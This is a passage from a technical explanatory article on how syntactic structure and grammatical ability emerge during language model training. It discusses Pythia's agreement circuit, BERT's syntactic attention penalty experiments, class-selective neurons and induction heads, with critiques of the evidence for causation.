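The model learns the contrasts at different times, while its training loss falls smoothly from 7.59 nats at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, without a single drop like BERT's. Its preference for grammatical sentences can also change steadily. For "this sketch" and similar pairs, the grammatical sentence's average log-probability is 2.34 nats below the ungrammatical one's at step 200 and 0.57 nats above it at step 600, with a gain of 0.3 to 1.1 nats every hundred steps. Accuracy rises from 17% to 72% over the same period. Much of this apparent jump occurs because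 the grammatical sentence becomes the more probable one in many pairs at similar times.

These models also learn early compared with BERT. They process roughly 100,000 tokens per step, slightly fewer than Chen and colleagues' BERT, whose BLiMP accuracy is still not far above chance at step 20,000. But they get a training signal from every token, have about half as many parameters, and use a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference can't be attributed to the direction of prediction alone. On most contrasts in the same experiments, a model with 35 million parameters reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than one with 130 million. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns earlier. The larger model's learning rate was half the smaller one's, which could also explain the result.

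Attention grows mainly in a few of the 64 heads, and the leading head differs between rules. It is in an early layer for determiners such as "this" and in later layers for subjects and verbs. This resembles the specialisation in BERT. However, the attention was measured from the tested word, for example from "references" to "Paula". In a left-to-right model, this attention can't affect the probability of "references" unless the tokenizer splits the word. It can affect only what comes after, and in "Raymond is selling this sketch." only the full stop follows "sketch". These heads are therefore a sign that the model tracks the grammatical relation, but they are unlikely to be the reason it chooses the right form.

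Muckatira and colleagues also compared the internal vectors for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each pair. Across pairs, the differences between these vectors spread over more independent directions after the unexposed pairs reach 80%. In BERT, however, intrinsic dimension falls after the capabilities onset. The two measures concern different sets of vectors, so they don't conflict, but learning grammar is evidently not always followed by a fall in complexity.

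### The agreement circuit keeps changing

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the circuit for subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The models had to continue phrases like "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A pair counted as correct only if the model got both phrases right, so a model that always preferred "is" would score 0%.

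At steps 256 and 512, the models always prefer the singular verb, and none reaches 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through the 143,000 steps of training, the median across the ten seeds is 96.9%, and Pythia-1b scores 99.0%. Accuracy later falls to 91.7% and 94.8%, respectively. Aoyama and Wilcox measured a jump in UAS at about step 250, so syntactic attention seems to come well before agreement in Pythia too, though no one has measured both on the same runs.

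Yao and colleagues also used a measure without a threshold, the agreement gap:

$$G = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$$

The gap should be positive after "The key to the cabinet" ($G^b$) and negative after "The keys to the cabinet" ($G^s$). The median gap for the ten seeds is already 3.35 at step 2,000, compared with 3.39 at the end, so the early rise isn't just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

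They then tested which components control the gap. To test whether a set of components $C$ is necessary, they replaced its activations with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. To test whether it is sufficient, they kept the singular sentence but gave $C$ the activations it has in the plural one:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

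A necessity of 100% means the preference for the right verb disappears without $C$. A sufficiency of 100% means changing $C$ has the same effect as changing the subject from singular to plural.

The table shows the results of these tests at different stages. The neurons are feed-forward units at the subject's position, and each count is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. For the two heads, both in Pythia-1b, the figure is the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores.

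| Step | Neurons, Pythia-1b | Neurons, median of ten Pythia-410m seeds | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 22 | 4% | 67% |

The circuit shrinks by a factor of more than 20 after the model has learned the task, with most of the shrinkage before step 18,000. Yao and colleagues call the early circuit diffuse, but it is diffuse only relative to the later one, since its 555 neurons are 0.4% of the 131,000 in Pythia-1b's feed-forward layers. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

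Meanwhile, one head replaces another. The neurons mostly stay the same, but they switch from the old head to the new one. In all ten Pythia-410m seeds, the set of the three most important heads changes between steps 2,000 and 143,000, and in six of them the leading head changes too.

Two seeds are exceptions to the shrinking. Their neuron counts rose from 12 to 30 and from 35 to 255 after sudden increases in loss late in training. Almost none of the earlier neurons remained in the new sets, so a circuit can break up and re-form long after the model first learns the rule.

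In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries that information forward, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb raise or lower the probability of each verb form. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing them with the activations from the plural sentence changes the gap to −2.29. A full reversal would be −3.48, so the sufficiency is 83%.

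They chose some of the neurons by hand, so a smaller or better circuit may exist. The circuit they found also works on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, and on verbs they hadn't used to find it. But its sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons at the end of the circuit may respond only when the preceding word is a noun.

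UAS would probably miss this kind of reorganisation because it uses the best head for each relation at each checkpoint, so it can stay level while one head replaces another. Similar changes could have occurred in BERT while its UAS held steady after the jump, and the heads researchers find in a finished model may not be the ones that were active when it learned the rule. Timkey and Linzen couldn't check this for their subject-finding heads in GPT-2 because its intermediate checkpoints aren't public, but they suggest repeating their test on Pythia.

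## Does the attention structure cause the grammatical ability?

In Pythia, one attention head can take over from another while subject–verb agreement stays accurate, as Yao and colleagues found. The heads that a network needs for learning a rule may therefore differ from the heads it relies on later, and the statement that syntactic attention causes grammatical ability could mean several things:

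- The attention structure forms before the ability.
- A network can't learn the ability without the structure.
- The structure is enough to produce the ability.
- The finished network still uses the structure.

The baseline runs are good evidence that the attention structure comes before the grammatical ability, at least in that set-up, so it's unlikely that the ability produces the structure. But something else could produce both. For example, better word vectors might help attention heads find grammatical parents and, a few thousand steps later, help the network prefer grammatical sentences without using those heads.

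Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together, and gave the BERT result as an example. That's reasonable, but in these runs GLUE scores, predictions from contexts of every length and the complexity of the network's vectors also change at about the same time as UAS.

The delay between the two onsets suggests that the attention structure alone is not enough to produce grammatical ability. If it were, BLiMP accuracy should rise along with UAS, but it starts rising later, even when training rewards the structure. Apparently something else has to develop before the network can use the information from the attention heads. Gopalani and colleagues saw this directly in their matrix task, where fully trained attention weights did not help a partly trained network.

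### Comparing 25 finished models

Training runs that differ only in their seed provide another kind of evidence. Saphra argued in the Quanta Magazine interview that if structure and behaviour vary together across many such runs, they are probably linked. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 25 finished MultiBERTs models and found that a model's UAS predicted neither its loss nor its BLiMP accuracy.

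They report R² values of −2821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP accuracy. These can't be squared correlations, since a square is never negative. In its general form, R² compares a set of predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with the true values $y_i$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

$R^2$ is negative whenever the predictions do worse than always guessing the average. A straight line fitted to the same data by least squares never does worse than that, so Chen and colleagues must have calculated something else, though they don't explain what.

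They may have compared the two lists of numbers directly, as if one were a forecast of the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that UAS averages 0.44, BLiMP accuracy 0.80 and the loss 1.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula then gives about −2,810 for the loss and −325 for BLiMP accuracy. A difference in scale alone could therefore produce values like the reported ones, and the results would hardly change even if the measures were perfectly correlated. This means the printed values are not evidence for or against a correlation. The evidence against one is the plotted points, which show no clear trend.

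Even a true lack of correlation would be weak evidence about whether a network needs the structure, because all 25 models have it. Suppose each extra point of UAS raised BLiMP accuracy by 0.6 points, roughly the ratio of the two rises in the baseline runs. If the finished models' UAS had a standard deviation of only 1 point, and other differences between seeds added a standard deviation of 2 points to BLiMP accuracy, the correlation would be 0.29. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the test would miss this effect about 70% of the time. If the standard deviation of UAS were 10 points instead, the same effect would produce a correlation of 0.95.

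The correlation could also be zero because the benefit of syntactic attention levels off, as it may have done in the promoted runs. If all the finished models had enough of it, they would show no relationship. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude from the 25 models that the strength of syntactic attention doesn't causally explain a model's eventual grammatical ability. That may be right for differences among models that already have the structure, but it doesn't establish what happens when the structure never forms.

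Induction heads provide a similar case. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports on eight small left-to-right models whose best induction heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The correlation between these scores and the models' gains from context was 0.57, which isn't significant with eight models. But switching off the best induction head made copying clearly worse in three of them. So a structure can contribute to a model's performance even when its strength doesn't reliably predict which models do better.

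### Side effects and vestigial structures

Chen and colleagues gave the missing correlation as a reason to doubt that syntactic attention matters. Saphra had made a more general case for such doubts in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, in The Gradient. She objects to explaining a network only from its final state, because a structure's history can determine what it means. Some structures are vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost their original function. Others, which biologists call spandrels, are by-products that never had the function they seem to serve. Chen and colleagues mention the human chin as a possible example.

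Saphra's example from language is the sentence "My uncle drove me to a football match". A network may link "football" and "match" because of their grammatical relation, or just because the two words often occur together. It's hard to tell which from the finished network alone, but Saphra thinks the order of learning helps. Language models learn local patterns first, and learn longer-distance relations more easily when these build on short, familiar phrases, which suggests that some models build up sentences hierarchically. She also concedes that causal claims need interventions, just as biologists have to expose bacteria to antibiotics to study antibiotic resistance.

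Different histories for BERT's syntactic heads would lead to different results in two experiments:

| History of the heads | Researchers remove them from the finished network | Researchers stop them from forming |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for learning and still in use | Grammar gets worse | Grammar gets worse |
| Needed for learning, now vestigial | Little effect | Grammar gets worse |
| Side effect | Little effect | Little effect |
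| Side effect to which other components have adapted | Grammar gets worse | Little effect |

The last row needs some explanation. Suppose a head adds a useless signal to a token's vector, and a later layer has learned to subtract it. If researchers switch off the head, the later layer still subtracts the signal, and predictions get worse even though the head never helped. Chen and colleagues point out that the same could happen with a vestigial head, so damage from removing a head doesn't prove that the network uses the information it carries.

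The suppressed models' low BLiMP scores are evidence against both kinds of side effect, provided that the penalty lowered the scores by keeping the syntactic heads from forming. The scores don't show whether the finished baseline still uses its syntactic heads, and Chen and colleagues don't report removing any heads from it. Timkey and Linzen found that redirecting four subject-finding heads in GPT-2 had a limited effect. This makes it a real possibility that the baseline no longer relies on its syntactic heads, though their test involved a different kind of model and only a few heads.

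### Do attention weights show what a network uses?

All of this assumes that attention weights have something to do with how a network processes grammar, which researchers have disputed since 2019. Kadem and Zheng describe the experiments in which very different weights led to the same predictions. They also describe work by Serrano and Smith, who compared attention weights with how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in each token and found only a weak correlation. Removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes had a large one.

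Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg then turned faithfulness into a test, in which removing the components an explanation marks as important should harm the model and removing the others should not.

Redundancy makes the results of this test hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one, so the importance of each head depends on whether the other is present. Redundancy seems to be common in BERT. When Michel and colleagues switched off its 144 heads one at a time, most of the removals had very little effect.

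A high UAS makes an explanation plausible, because the links match a linguist's, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model's computation. Even a head that puts a large weight on "builds" may be collecting something other than the verb, because by the middle layers the vector at "builds" can also contain information about "bird" and "nests".

The training-time experiment avoids part of this problem because it changes attention and measures grammar separately. Its result is more surprising if many attention patterns can support the same predictions, since the suppressed network should then have had alternatives, yet it did not match the unsuppressed network on BLiMP within 300,000 steps. However, the network can still use some grammatical information that the penalty doesn't suppress, so the experiment tests only the effect of removing strong direct attention between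 linked words, not all grammatical structure.

### What else does the penalty change?

The penalty might also have lowered BLiMP accuracy for reasons unrelated to syntactic heads, most obviously by reducing attention to nearby words. A head that always attends to the next word incurs the penalty on three of the four grammatical links in "My bird builds ugly nests", even though its attention doesn't depend on grammar. To weaken the head's attention on only those three pairs, the network would first have to identify which pairs are grammatically linked. It's much easier for training to weaken the head's attention to neighbours in general.

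The suppressed model attends weakly to the nearest words, so it might have trouble learning word order and common short phrases. It could then do badly on BLiMP even if specialised syntactic heads were unimportant.

The attention taken away from linked words also has to go somewhere else. Attention to the separator may do little harm, but attention to unrelated words mixes irrelevant information into the token's vector, which later layers have to filter out. And the penalty adds a second gradient to every update, which could make learning harder in general. The promoted models' BLiMP scores count against that last possibility. But rewarding attention between linked words also encourages local attention, so we can't use those models to learn what happens when a network loses local attention.

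The penalty depends on spaCy's parses, so it gives the suppressed model information about which words belong together, which the baseline lacked. The model could in principle learn to recognise linked words in order to keep attention off them. This side effect should have helped the suppressed model, so it can't explain the low scores.

Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may also affect a related factor, and that the cause may be something "strongly associated with" SAS rather than SAS itself. They argue that the intervention's effects should still come from changes in how the network represents syntax, because it specifically targets syntactic structure. They also note that when they move the structure onset, the capabilities onset still follows it.

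The timing argument is the most persuasive of these. In the briefly suppressed models, the penalty ends at step 3,000, long before UAS jumps. If BLiMP accuracy still takes off soon after UAS does, a continuing side effect of the penalty can't be the reason. But anything closely tied to the syntactic heads would shift with them. Suppose heads that attend to nearby words form first, and both the syntactic heads and BLiMP accuracy depend on them. Speeding up or delaying these local heads would then shift both onsets together.

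The claim of precise targeting is harder to accept because so many of the penalised pairs are neighbours. Attention to nearby words is strongly associated with syntactic attention, so the concession about related causes includes the main rival explanation. The experiment therefore shows that something in or near the syntactic attention matters for learning grammar, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that SAS itself is necessary.

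### A control matched for distance

Penalizing unrelated pairs of words that are as far apart as the linked ones would separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. The same control would also help explain the benefit of brief suppression. In the example sentence, "builds" and "ugly" are adjacent but unlinked, while "my" and "builds" are unlinked and two words apart, the same distance as the verb and its object.

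The sentence has three linked pairs of adjacent words and only one unlinked pair, so to match them, the experimenters would have to count the unlinked pair three times or take more pairs from other sentences. Using the same $\lambda$ would also give a weaker penalty for unlinked pairs, because a network normally puts less attention on unlinked words. It would be fairer to adjust $\lambda$ until both penalties reduce attention at each distance by the same amount.

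If BLiMP accuracy under this control stayed near the baseline's 74% at step 100,000, the lower score in the suppressed runs would have to come from suppressing the grammatical links. If it fell to 67%, as it did under the syntactic penalty, the loss of local attention would be enough to explain the lower score. Three seeds would probably be too few to distinguish these outcomes. Given how much the scores varied between runs, researchers would need about eight seeds per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference.

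Chen and colleagues report no control of this kind. Aoyama and Wilcox offer a partial comparison with their penalty on copying by induction heads. The syntactic penalty lowered GPT-2's BLiMP accuracy, and the copying penalty lowered its scores for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. These results would be better evidence of a specific effect if the copying penalty left BLiMP accuracy intact. Even that wouldn't settle the question of distance, because Aoyama and Wilcox built the copying penalty around repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head has to look back a long way.

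### Class-selective neurons

Researchers have used the same approach on structures in image classifiers, in some respects more thoroughly. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos studied the class-selective neurons from Saphra's example, which respond mainly to one kind of picture. Leavitt later became one of the authors of the BERT paper. They measured a neuron's selectivity by

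$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. (They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A term in the training loss then discouraged or encouraged selectivity, much as the syntactic regularizer does with attention.

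They chose this method because removing neurons after training can't show whether a network needed to learn selectivity at all. In a ResNet18 network, a mild penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 with no significant change in accuracy compared with the ordinary network. Even stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried.

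These results are much more reliable than the BLiMP results for BERT because they use 20 seeds per setting. They are also more complicated than Saphra's summary in Quanta Magazine suggests, since reducing selectivity by about a third produced the improvement, and eliminating nearly all of it did some harm.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalty had only spread selectivity across several neurons instead of reducing it. They found that even the most selective weighted combinations of neurons became less selective as the penalty got stronger. Chen and colleagues report no comparable check. For BERT, one could train a classifier like Clark and colleagues' on all of the suppressed model's heads together. If it still found most words' parents, the network would have kept much of its grammatical structure in a form that UAS doesn't detect, and the low BLiMP scores would need another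 explanation.

It's odd that networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for the reason in the early training of ResNet-50, a larger network. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rises sharply during the first epoch and drops again over the next few. Strongly penalizing selectivity in these layers from the start lowered accuracy for the rest of training. Starting the same penalty after one epoch, or after as many as five, made little difference.

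They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial. Removing neurons from the finished network would not have revealed their early importance, since removing the most selective ones from these layers did less harm than removing neurons at random. In their BERT experiments, Chen and colleagues varied when the penalty ended but always started it at step 0. Starting it after BLiMP accuracy had levelled off would test whether BERT still needs syntactic attention once it has learned grammar.

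The classifier result is open to doubt because the selectivity penalty could have overwhelmed the actual task in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues multiplied average selectivity by 20 before adding it to the loss, so a selectivity of 0.3 would add 6. For comparison, a network guessing among 1,000 classes starts with a loss of 6.9. A penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference, even when applied from the start. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also did a lot of harm. The researchers infer that the network naturally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but any strong interference in the first epoch may be harmful. The BERT result doesn't have quite the same problem, because rewarding syntactic attention didn't lower BLiMP accuracy.

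### Induction heads

Induction heads are the closest comparison, because they are also attention heads that form abruptly while the loss drops. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that in-context learning improves at the same time, and suggested that the formation of these heads produces a wide range of in-context abilities. Chen and colleagues report that Olsson's group also tested whether the heads caused an early jump in training by changing the transformer's architecture to imitate the induction mechanism.

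Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy instead. They trained a left-to-right model with a billion parameters but left some predictions out of the loss. These were the positions where the model could have found the right token by looking for an earlier occurrence of the same two-token sequence. That excluded 31.7% of the tokens. For comparison, they also trained a model that left out the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were as follows:

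| Positions left out of the loss | Accuracy at repeating random sequences | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Positions that copying could predict | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Leaving out random positions had almost no effect, so the loss of copying ability must depend on which positions were left out, not on the smaller amount of training signal. A penalty matched for distance would serve as the same kind of control in the BERT experiment.

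The ordinary model developed induction heads with scores above 80% in 12 of its 128 heads. The model without the incentive to copy developed one, which emerged gradually over 1,800 steps. It still learned tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Across 34 such tasks, its average accuracy at the end of training was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, so that copying couldn't help, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Both models picked up this ability at about the same time.

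The sudden formation of induction heads coincides with a rise in in-context learning, but only some kinds of in-context learning depend on these heads. BERT may be similar, since suppressing syntactic attention had a lasting effect on BLiMP accuracy but only a temporary one on most of the GLUE average. Şahin and colleagues don't show that a model can do without induction heads entirely, because one strong head remained. Their main comparison also uses a single seed, though two additional runs showed similar trends.

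Removing induction heads from finished models gives a different impression of their importance. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small share of the strongest heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Those tasks differ from the ones above, so the findings don't conflict. But a model may well come to rely on heads that another model learns to do without. Tests on finished models also need to compare induction heads with other components. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer as the best induction head affected copying about as much as, or more than, switching off the head.

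Testing whether a structure is enough by itself requires a much simpler network than BERT. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network whose state can be described by 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head still formed, slightly faster than before, without any change in the other 16. BERT's grammatical ability has no such short description, and promoting syntactic attention in a full network is a poor substitute for this test because the rest of the network keeps learning too.

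Şahin and colleagues cite syntactic attention in BERT as a case where an ability does seem to depend on a structure forming first. Their own result may differ partly because the methods differ. Leaving positions out of the loss makes copying less useful for training but doesn't restrict how the network uses attention. The syntactic penalty discourages a specific attention pattern even where it would help. An ability might survive the first kind of intervention but not the second.

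Removing the incentive for syntactic attention in the same way would be hard, because almost every word is easier to predict from its grammatical neighbours. An alternative might be to give some training tokens more weight than others. Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who used this method to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters. If similar weights could delay BERT's syntactic heads, researchers could test whether BLiMP accuracy also rises later, without penalising attention to anything.
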